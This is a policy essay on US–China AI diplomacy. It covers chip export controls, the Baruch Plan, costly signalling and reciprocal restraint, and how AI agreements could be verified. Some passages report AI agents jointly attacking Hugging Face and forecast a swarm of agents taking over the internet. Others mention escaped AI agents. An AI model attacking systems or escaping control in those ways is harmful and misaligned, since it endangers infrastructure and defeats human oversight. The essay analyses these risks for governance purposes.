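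The dispute over smuggling became a scandal in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone US officials suspect of spying for China. Huang disputed that suspicion. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days after he resigned. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) notes that the affair has revived the question of whether Washington does enough to keep its chips out of China. Huang had long been the industry's best-known critic of the controls. On 3 December, he told a Senate committee that he now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had obeyed the rules. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

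Nvidia announced new checks three days before the hearing. Companies that rent out its chips will have to use a tool that verifies their users' identities and locations, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026).

China's most powerful countermeasure has been to restrict minerals that other countries' factories need. In 2023, it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. In October 2025, it announced broad controls on rare earths, then suspended them as part of a truce with Trump. Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying some American chips. In 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20 chip, just after Washington allowed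 sales to resume.

China's foreign ministry called the November rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law to govern other countries' companies, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked it to resume consultations.

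### The case that controls block cooperation

The first objection to the controls is that they treat China's progress as the danger. The November rule applies to any company with its headquarters in China, whether it designs weapons or searches for cancer drugs. The customer's nationality triggers the licence requirement, though officials can consider the purpose when they decide whether to grant a licence. Morrison Foerster describes the aim of the controls since 2022 as limiting Chinese companies' ability to develop frontier AI for both military and civilian purposes. Anthropic, which supports the controls, wants them tightened so that democracies can "lock in" their lead. BIS justifies its rule on grounds of American national security, although one could also defend the controls as a way to reduce the number of laboratories that might lose control of a powerful system.

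The controls also make a joint limit on AI look to Beijing like a permanent disadvantage. Such a limit would probably apply to computing power. If the two governments froze their largest data centres at their present size, Colossus 2 would remain about 14 times as large as Horinger, and China would lose its chance to catch up.

Suppose instead that the two countries agreed on a common ceiling of 150,000 H100s per site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028, so the ceiling would not restrict it before then, but SpaceX would have to switch off nearly nine-tenths of Colossus 2. A common ceiling would therefore favour China, while a freeze would favour the United States. The export controls make a compromise harder to reach because China can blame the United States for its weaker starting position.

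Countries have accepted unequal limits before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan could keep three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each kept. But Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty. A ratio of 14 to one would be much harder to defend at home.

Beijing has raised the controls in AI talks from the start. The official Chinese summary of the May 2024 Geneva meeting, *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (gov.cn, 2024), recorded China's "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression". The American side had complained about China's misuse of AI, according to *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024). A commentary in the state-run Global Times accepted that the two countries had a duty to lead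 on AI rules, but called it a fantasy to suppress China and expect it to "dance to the tune" of the United States.

Washington kept export controls on AI chips and chip-making machines off the agenda for the September 2026 talks in New York, according to Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these controls as the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Beijing has since called the November rule a departure from what the two presidents agreed, and its main AI safety framework lists such controls among the risks of AI.

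All this is good evidence that the controls anger Beijing, but weaker evidence that they prevent cooperation. In September, China agreed to the incident channel although chips were not up for negotiation. In November, Xi discussed AI with Trump on the day the new rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips remained unresolved. So far, though, Beijing has protested but kept talking. Neither government has proposed a binding limit on AI development, so nobody knows whether Beijing would reject one because of the controls.

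### The case that controls help

Supporters argue that the controls give Washington something to trade. A May 2026 CNAS report finds that manufacturers can't make AI chips fast enough to meet demand, which gives the United States more leverage. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

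Washington has so far traded access to chips for things other than AI safety. The H200 decision followed a trade summit and gave the US government 25% of the proceeds, but China made no AI safety commitment in return. If the $2.4 billion of licensed sales consisted of chips at about $30,000 each, China received about 80,000 in one quarter, or roughly as much computing power as Horinger. China also has leverage, because it restricts exports of rare earths that American industry needs. Each US chip restriction gives Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei, so access to American chips may be worth less in negotiations in a few years.

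Another argument for the controls is that a country with a lead has time to slow down and make its systems safe, as Amodei wants the democracies to do. The American lead is long in chips but much shorter in models. Kyle Chan told a House committee that China's best models trail American ones by several months or more, and Raschka's index puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind. A year-long American pause would erase a lead of that size unless the controls also slowed China down, which is why people who want a pause often want tight controls too. The argument depends on the United States using its lead to slow down and work on safety. Trump has promised to outpace China and hasn't proposed a pause, and Chinese officials can't tell whether Washington intends to use its lead for safety or against them.

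Supporters also note that only a few companies can make advanced chips, which would make it easier to check compliance with a limit on computing power. Cottier and Bye showed that outsiders can learn a good deal about a Chinese data centre from satellites, although their highest estimate was four times their lowest. But the export controls could gradually make compliance harder to check. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold, but nobody has a reliable count of the smuggled ones, and the more China relies on Huawei, the fewer of its chips will appear in American records.

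### Keeping chips and safety apart

The third view is that Washington and Beijing can cooperate on safety while their dispute over chips continues. Its supporters can cite a Cold War precedent. From 1949 until 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of militarily useful technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. During the same period, Washington and Moscow signed the first treaties limiting their nuclear missiles. In 1987, Americans learnt that a Toshiba subsidiary had broken the embargo by selling the Soviets machines for making quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, but that December Reagan and Gorbachev still signed the treaty abolishing their countries' medium-range land-based missiles.

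The Soviet Union could build missiles largely without Western help, so the CoCom embargo didn't determine how many it had. The 1972 agreement froze land-based missile launchers at about 1,600 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States, so Moscow wasn't accepting a lower number forced on it by an American embargo. By contrast, Washington is now withholding the chips that a limit on AI training would count. The precedent therefore supports separate talks on matters such as incident warnings or DNA screening, where chips hardly matter, much better than it supports separate talks on limiting training.

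The September talks are the best recent evidence that the two subjects can be kept apart. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi didn't need a formal agreement, only to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries, according to ABC News. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, is more cautious, arguing that no dialogue can be fully separated from the wider relationship. It correctly predicted that export controls would remain an issue in later talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that by late November, analysts were warning that the new curbs could test the truce between the two countries. If the truce collapsed, officials might stop meeting about AI too, since the same people negotiate on both.

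### Trading fewer controls for safety commitments

Washington could relax some controls in return for safety commitments it can verify. For this to make sense, American officials would have to believe that the commitments reduced the danger by more than the extra chips increased it. They would also have to expect to catch cheating before the chips made much difference. Chinese officials would have to believe that Washington would keep supplying the chips, and that the chips contained no hidden way to track them or switch them off.

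Washington's record since 2025 gives Beijing little reason to trust that a deal on chips would last. Washington banned H20 sales and allowed them again within three months, and it restricted chip rentals less than a year after allowing H200 sales. Congress or the next president could cancel any deal. A Chinese company that redesigned its data centres around American chips might lose its supply in the middle of training a model. Huawei's chips are weaker, but Washington can't withdraw them.

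Both governments would therefore prefer to start with concessions they could withdraw:

| Concession | Who makes it | How easily it could be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Licences to rent chips abroad | United States | Within weeks, by cutting off the customer |
| Sales of H200 chips | United States | Future sales could stop, but delivered chips would keep working |
| Sales of chip-making machines | United States | Hardly at all, since factories would keep the machines and the skills |
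| Continued exports of rare earths | China | Within weeks, though buyers could stockpile |
| Inspections and test results | China | Visits could stop, but Americans would keep what they had learnt |
| Holding back dangerous model weights | China | At any moment, and publication would then be permanent |

Access to rented chips is the most practical offer the United States could make, because China would never possess the chips. It is also valuable, since Chinese companies rent so many. But *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that those companies could rent them legally until November. Beijing might therefore feel that it was making concessions to recover something Washington had just taken.

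Washington could reduce the risk of selling chips by delivering them in batches. If it promised three million H200s over three years, each quarterly batch would contain 250,000. Washington would lose one batch if it discovered a violation within a quarter, but a million chips, or about twelve Horingers, if discovery took a year. How quickly it could detect violations would therefore determine how large a deal it could safely offer.

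Whether to offer chips also depends on the commitment sought. China would benefit from screening its own DNA orders and from hearing about escaped American AI agents, so Washington shouldn't need to offer chips for either. Doing so might even be harmful, because Beijing would learn to withhold useful safety measures until it got something in return. It would make more sense to offer chips for commitments that require China to give up a real advantage, such as not publishing the weights of its most dangerous models.

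American officials could try this on a small scale soon. Data centres that already rent large numbers of chips to Chinese companies must obtain licences by 17 February 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The Commerce Department could grant some of these licences on condition that the Chinese customer tests its models for biological and hacking dangers before release and reports serious incidents. If Washington imposed those conditions alone, Beijing would probably denounce them as more long-arm jurisdiction. Beijing would have less reason to object if the two governments had agreed on the tests beforehand and American companies had to pass them too.

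## Safety proposals read as bids for advantage

A government that proposes to limit a dangerous technology usually stands to gain something from the limit. Its rival can work out that gain from the proposal, but can't observe whether the proposer also fears the danger. This problem helped defeat the first plan to control nuclear weapons in 1946. It now affects how Washington and Beijing interpret each other's AI proposals.

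### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would control atomic energy from mining onwards, and inspectors would investigate violations, according to the encyclopedia article *Baruch Plan*. Other countries would stop trying to build atomic bombs, and the United States, the only country that had them, would give up its own in stages as the controls were put in place.

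Baruch based his plan on an earlier American report, which relied more on openness than on immediate punishment, as the Los Alamos National Laboratory explains. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that the report also avoided the question of the UN veto. Baruch added a provision that no country could use its veto to escape penalties for atomic violations. The veto was Moscow's main protection in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority.

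The order of the steps also favoured Washington. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its bomb programme early on, while the Americans kept their bombs until later. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal, and Moscow insisted on abolishing atomic weapons before setting up any international authority. In October, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the American plan as a device to preserve the US monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

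Molotov was largely right about the plan's effect, but historians give a more mixed account of its purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) finds that Truman and Baruch would not compromise, and that prominent American officials increasingly thought the United States could and should keep its atomic monopoly. The United States also exploded two atomic bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll that July, while the commission was considering the plan. Still, some of the original supporters of international control were sincere. Hatz cites work by Zaidi and Dafoe, who describe the postwar years as a rare moment when influential figures seriously considered giving up the monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the plan's failure on growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

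The Soviet counterproposal was no more trustworthy. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In October 1946, a scientific adviser to his delegation warned that the Soviet position looked weak because Moscow seemed to oppose any verification, and the next month Stalin approved a call for international inspection. The Wilson Center interprets these moves as an effort to deny Washington the political benefits of its atomic monopoly, which Stalin could pursue without thinking an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either.

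The commission approved its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

### Why rivals discount each other's offers

Suppose Beijing sees a 50% chance that Washington fears an AI catastrophe and a 50% chance that it only wants to stay ahead. Washington then proposes to freeze the largest data centres at their present size. A government that feared a catastrophe might well propose this, but so might one that only wanted to stay ahead, because the freeze would preserve its lead. If both were equally likely to propose it, the proposal would not change Beijing's estimate of Washington's motives.

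Suppose Washington offers to switch off some of its own data centres first. Beijing might expect such an offer from 30% of frightened governments but only 3% of ambitious ones. Receiving it would then raise Beijing's estimate that Washington is frightened from 50% to about 91%. Political scientists call such an offer a costly signal because it requires a sacrifice that most insincere parties wouldn't make. Baruch's plan was a weak signal because the United States would have made most of its sacrifices at the end.

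Psychologists have found a further problem called reactive devaluation, the tendency to value an offer less because an adversary made it. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) tested this with real peace plans in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. They showed Israeli Jews a plan written by the Israeli government, telling some that it was Israeli and others that it was Palestinian. Participants rated the same plan less favourably when they believed that Palestinians had written it.

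In a second study by Maoz and colleagues, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs devalued a Palestinian plan when they thought it came from the other side. Suspicion also divided Israeli Jews. When the researchers attributed a proposal to Israel's dovish government, Jewish "hawks", like Arab participants, considered it relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish "doves" did not.

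Lee Ross, one of the researchers, had earlier worked on a similar experiment about nuclear weapons with Constance Stillinger and others. They asked American passers-by about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' arsenals. When they attributed it to Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States, but only 44% did when they attributed it to Gorbachev. The figure was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts, which suggests that a neutral sponsor can preserve much of a proposal's appeal.

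Some of this discounting is reasonable. An adversary who wrote a plan may understand its effects better than the people reading it, so the adversary's enthusiasm is a reason for caution. This is especially true of AI, where the details of a limit on computing power could decide who benefits. The participants in these experiments were members of the public, whereas governments employ specialists to study the terms. But those specialists work for politicians, who have to defend any agreement to the public.

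### One essay attacked from both sides

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 is the clearest recent example. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

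But Amodei also wanted to keep China behind. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) says he thinks the democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects could overtake them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he urged Washington to keep powerful AI chips and the machines that make them out of China, and to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips or using them remotely. He expected such measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" if Washington and the companies carried them out well.

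China's foreign ministry replied in general terms on 14 September. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance, and called for "open and inclusive" development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The *Global Times* editorial was much harsher. It said the essay's real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Yet the newspaper also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, so even this hostile reply treated that risk as real.

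Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called Amodei's argument contradictory because Amodei asks for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The two aims are logically compatible, since a country can restrain a rival and still want a deal with it, but they are difficult to combine in practice. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Goldstein and Salib predict in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will refuse any deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place.

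Many Americans made the opposite accusation. Trump said that fears about AI served China, and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating them. Four days before the essay appeared, Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. Leavy called Amodei's plan a gift to China. Leavy objected to the slowdown and the *Global Times* to the chip controls, so each critic attacked the half of the plan that would disadvantage their own side.

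Chinese readers also have a specific reason to be suspicious of safety proposals. Safety researchers have promoted "compute governance", the idea of managing AI by managing the computing power it needs. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American chip controls partly to this idea. If one safety idea has already helped to justify restrictions on China, Beijing will be warier of the next.

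Such suspicion can be dangerous. Bauschard points out that Americans may regard a large lead in AI as a margin of safety, while China may see it as a sign that its time to act is running out. He cites a 2025 warning by the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

### Suspicion of the companies

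The suspicion about companies is different. It is that they describe AI as dangerous to sell it or to keep competitors out. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told the *Global Times* that a company whose technology seems to decide the future of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models.

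Some Americans share these doubts. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic, and the Associated Press noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, who doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone. Liu fears a future in which a few technology companies control most resources, but he keeps working because other companies would carry on if he stopped.

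Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that hurt developers of open models, just as Chinese companies gain customers by publishing their models. But a commercial motive doesn't make a warning false. OpenAI and METR have both published accounts of the Hugging Face attack, Amodei's main example, so readers don't have to take his word for it. His claim that a swarm could take over the internet within a year is a forecast, so readers have more reason to ask who benefits if they believe it.

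### Beijing's plans for global governance

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration released its own AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan covers computing infrastructure, open-source sharing, technical standards and help for developing countries. It also covers testing AI for risks and sharing information about threats. Also on 26 July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai.

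Washington treats such plans as attempts to gain influence. The American plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. In September 2025, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' efforts to assert centralised control over AI. The National Institute for Public Policy also sees the proposed organisation as a bid for influence and a rival to Western testing institutes.

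Chinese experts describe China's AI cooperation as generosity. Zhou Bo of Tsinghua University said in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) that it mostly serves the needs of developing countries, through open-source models, infrastructure and training, and that developed countries could join in. The Global Times editorial *'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?* (July 2026) contrasted this approach with an American belief that only a monopoly on AI can bring security.

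Both descriptions may be accurate. A country that gets a free Chinese model and help running it benefits, but it may then buy Chinese cloud services and adopt Chinese technical standards. Basing an organisation in Shanghai would also give Beijing more say over its staff and agenda. American-led bodies give Washington similar advantages, which Americans tend to notice less.

### Four tests of a proposal

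A government can learn something about a proposal without reading its rival's mind. It can ask whether the proposal binds the proposer, who would end up behind, whether anyone could check compliance, and whether the proposer already does at home what it asks of others. Amodei's plan comes from a company and China's from a government, but they are the most prominent recent proposals from each country:

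| Test | Amodei's plan | China's Action Plan and proposed organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Does it bind the proposer? | Partly. Anthropic commits itself to outside evaluators, but not to slowing down alone | No. It sets no limit on Chinese AI |
| Who would end up behind? | China, by design | Nobody directly, though China would gain influence |
| Can others check compliance? | Partly. Evaluators would work inside companies, but Beijing would have to trust them | Hardly. It provides for no inspections |
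| Does the proposer do it at home? | Anthropic has begun with its own first step. Washington requires nothing similar | Partly. China tests chatbots before release, but mainly for forbidden content |

Amodei's plan does better on commitments and checks. Giving outsiders the access of an employee will expose company secrets, so Anthropic's promise to do so is some evidence of sincerity. The promise is weaker evidence for Beijing than for Americans, because METR, the evaluator he names, is also American. The plan does badly on the question Chinese readers care about most, since Amodei openly wants the United States to be further ahead.

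China's proposals would not hold the United States back, which is easier to achieve when a plan limits nobody. Beijing's draft export controls on AI also weaken its call for open sharing, but they don't fully contradict it because they exempt technology that is already public.

A low score doesn't prove bad faith, because the proposer may be sincere but unable to promise more. Amodei, for example, can't promise that Washington will slow down. A high score can also mislead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt the development of superintelligence, with thorough verification and limits on training. They accept that this would give up the American lead, so Beijing could hardly call the plan a trick to preserve it. But a research institute doesn't control that lead, so its plan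 is little evidence of what the US government would accept.

### When a proposal is both sincere and advantageous

Most safety proposals are both an honest response to danger and a manoeuvre for advantage, because governments seldom propose limits that would only hurt them. People often argue as if a proposal must be one or the other. Moscow, for example, donated effective smallpox vaccine and gained influence by doing so.

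The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example from AI. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal, so China would slow down too. The project openly counts this as a benefit. But the slowdown would hurt the United States first and most, and Beijing would have little ground to object that its companies had less to copy. The chip controls would also slow China, but they restrict only China's computing power.

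The proposer's advantage matters most when it comes at the other side's expense. A Chinese official who thinks Amodei is sincere should still object to a plan that leaves China permanently behind. An American official who suspects that Beijing wants an incident channel mainly for prestige can still accept it, because warnings about escaped systems would be useful. The Institute for Law & AI favours a truce that would preserve the balance of power by letting both countries reach transformative AI at about the same time. Each government could judge such terms by their effects, although it would still need to know whether the other was complying.

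A government that doubts a proposal can also make a counteroffer. Beijing could offer to admit evaluators to Chinese laboratories if Washington made them compulsory in American ones and let both governments choose the evaluators. If Washington accepted, the two countries would have a safety measure that each could verify. A refusal would give Beijing better evidence for its suspicions.

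## Reciprocal restraint compared with formal agreements

The United States and China could limit dangerous AI through a formal agreement or through reciprocal unilateral restraint, in which each country limits itself voluntarily and continues only if the other does something comparable. Reciprocal restraint is quicker to put in place but easier to abandon than a formal agreement, which can include inspections and agreed penalties. The United States and the Soviet Union tried both approaches during the Cold War, and the results depended largely on how well each country could monitor the other.

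### From parallel statements to treaties

The loosest arrangement is a pair of parallel statements. When the 1972 agreement that froze US and Soviet missile launchers expired in October 1977, each government separately declared that it would keep to the limits if the other did. An informal understanding goes further, because the two sides negotiate its terms, but it is not legally binding. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's brother Robert privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, and then refused to put the promise in writing. A treaty is binding under international law, and the United States can join one only if two-thirds of the Senate consents.

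Charles Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, argues that states may forgo treaties to avoid a visible pledge, escape ratification, keep the freedom to renegotiate, or act quickly. He adds that they then lose a way to show they take a promise seriously, since a treaty is conspicuous and breaking it does more damage to a state's reputation.

Most of these reasons apply strongly to AI. A limit on AI systems' hacking ability might need revising several times a year, and few senators would want to vote for a concession to China. Secrecy is less useful than it was in the deal over US missiles in Turkey, because AI companies have to know about a limit to obey it.

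### Osgood's graduated reciprocation

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood described how a country could start a series of matching concessions without negotiating first. He called the method graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. It works roughly like this:

1. A government announces that it will take a series of steps to reduce tension, and explains why.
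2. It announces each step in advance, choosing steps that the rival can check.
3. It invites the rival to respond in some way of its own choosing, but does not demand a response.
4. It carries out each step on schedule, and keeps going for a while even if the rival does nothing.
5. It takes bigger steps if the rival responds and smaller ones if it doesn't.
6. It keeps enough military strength to retaliate throughout, and resists firmly if the rival tries to exploit its restraint.

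Washington could begin by making CAISI's reviews of frontier models compulsory, publishing the overall scores and inviting Beijing to respond. Beijing might add a biological weapons test to its own compulsory assessment. Washington could then stop American companies from publishing the weights of models that failed the tests. The first step would risk little because it would make Americans safer even if Beijing ignored it. For the same reason, Beijing would learn little from it about whether Washington was willing to make sacrifices for cooperation, so later steps would have to involve greater sacrifices.

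The method suits an assurance game, in which the rival would prefer mutual restraint but doubts that it will get it. A rival that prefers to race whatever happens will accept the concessions and keep racing. To limit that risk, Osgood proposed starting with small concessions and stopping if the rival did not reciprocate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This plan shares Osgood's logic but begins with a large step, which he would have saved for later.

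### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

In March 1958, the Soviet Union finished a series of nuclear tests and announced that it would stop testing if others did. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. After that, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped, without a treaty or inspectors.

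The moratorium lasted two years and ten months. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to test unless the West did. France, an American ally which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev told his nuclear scientists to prepare new tests while his diplomats were still negotiating a ban. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August that it would resume testing and exploded a bomb on 1 September. It set off dozens more that autumn, including the largest ever. The United States was less prepared and did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962.

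The Soviet Union ended the moratorium openly but had hidden its preparations, which the arrangement did not forbid. A pause in training AI models would have the same weakness. A company could keep collecting chips, data and better algorithms, then start a much larger training run the day the pause ended. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this an overhang of unused progress. They point out that almost every plan to slow AI creates one, and that thieves or leakers could also pass the unused algorithms to other developers. In their view, an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained.

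### Kennedy's halt and the test ban treaty

Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. Yet on 10 June 1963, he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Other countries could check this pledge without inspections, because explosions in the atmosphere spread radioactive debris that can be detected from far away. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full, and on 2 July Khrushchev proposed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators finished it that month, and it took effect in October.

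These events are weaker evidence for gradual restraint than the sociologist Amitai Etzioni suggested in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), which treated them as a successful trial. Khrushchev had agreed to receive American negotiators before Kennedy spoke, and the previous year's missile crisis had frightened both leaders. The United States had also finished a long series of atmospheric tests in November 1962, so it gave up little by stopping. But the speech probably made the treaty easier to conclude. The treaty made the restraint last, and neither superpower tested in the atmosphere again.

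The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty did not cover underground nuclear tests because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how to verify a ban. Underground tests are easier to hide than other tests and can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, while Moscow offered two or three and suspected that the inspectors would be spies. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after signing the treaty than it had before.

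### The cuts of 1991

The fastest case of reciprocal restraint began after a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and thousands of its short-range nuclear weapons were in republics that might soon be independent countries. On 5 September, President George H. W. Bush asked his advisers for proposals. On 27 September, he announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. He asked Mikhail Gorbachev to do the same, and eight days later Gorbachev announced similar cuts.

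By contrast, the treaty on long-range weapons that the two men signed in July had taken nine years to negotiate. It took effect in December 1994, three years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Negotiators working at that pace could not have dealt in time with the short-range weapons, all of which the Soviet and Russian armed forces had moved to Russia by May 1992.

Neither side let the other inspect its cuts. Estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to more than 20,000 warheads, so even an exact count of the remaining weapons would not have shown how large the cuts were. Russian officials say they cut the stock by about three-quarters, while American officials have complained that Russia did not keep all its promises. The United States could accept that doubt because it no longer needed most of its own weapons of this kind. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons had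 also required little sacrifice, but the Soviet Union did not match it.

| Case | Speed | Durability | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | A few months | Under three years | Secret preparation for new tests |
| Kennedy's halt and the treaty, 1963 | Four months from speech to treaty in force | Still in force | Easy to detect, because it left out underground tests |
| Cuts in short-range weapons, 1991 | Eight days for the reply | Destroyed weapons stayed destroyed, but Russia kept many others | Impossible to rule out |

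Governments could abandon the moratorium at any time, whereas the 1991 cuts destroyed weapons that would take time and money to replace. Most limits on AI resemble the moratorium. A company can delete a model, but it keeps the chips and the knowledge needed to train another.

### When inspection reveals too much

Rivals seldom negotiate inspections, even though unverified restraint may be fragile. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their government to attack or overtake the country they inspect. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991. Together, these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming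 over two centuries. Iraq's fears about inspections had some basis, since American officials later acknowledged that US spies had worked under cover on the UN inspection teams.

The worked example of the AI race shows how much inspection a deal might need. With C at 3, racing alone was worth 0.7, mutual restraint 0.5 and mutual racing 0.05. If both countries promise restraint, and a country caught cheating ends up in a mutual race, each does better to keep its promise when the chance of being caught is above about 31%. Inspections can therefore deter cheating even if they are far from perfect. But if every inspection good enough to reach 31% also showed the inspectors how to copy a model or sabotage a data centre, the two governments would still have no deal. The required chance of being caught rises if a cheating country can build a lasting lead before anyone notices, as it can when new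 capabilities stay hidden.

AI companies face a small version of this trade-off with each other. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements of the company's progress to help the industry agree on safety standards. Pachocki accepts that the measurements give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A government would be less willing to give its rivals a clearer picture of its military data centres.

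### How governments could check limits on AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks verification into four questions: whether the declared computing work produced the models and outputs its owner claims, whether those models have the properties the rules require, whether the declared jobs account for everything known data centres have done, and whether anyone has hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and identified six largely independent ways to look for violations, so that one method can catch what another misses.

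| Method | What governments could use now | What needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Sales records, counts of chips and security cameras | Chips that report their location and resist tampering |
| Data centre inspection | Visits and satellite images | Inspections that do not expose models or data |
| Monitoring of computation | Logs kept by the operator | Secure chips, network taps and sensors that can confirm the logs |
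| Whistleblowers and interviews | Protected reporting channels and routine interviews | Evidence of how well they work against a determined state |

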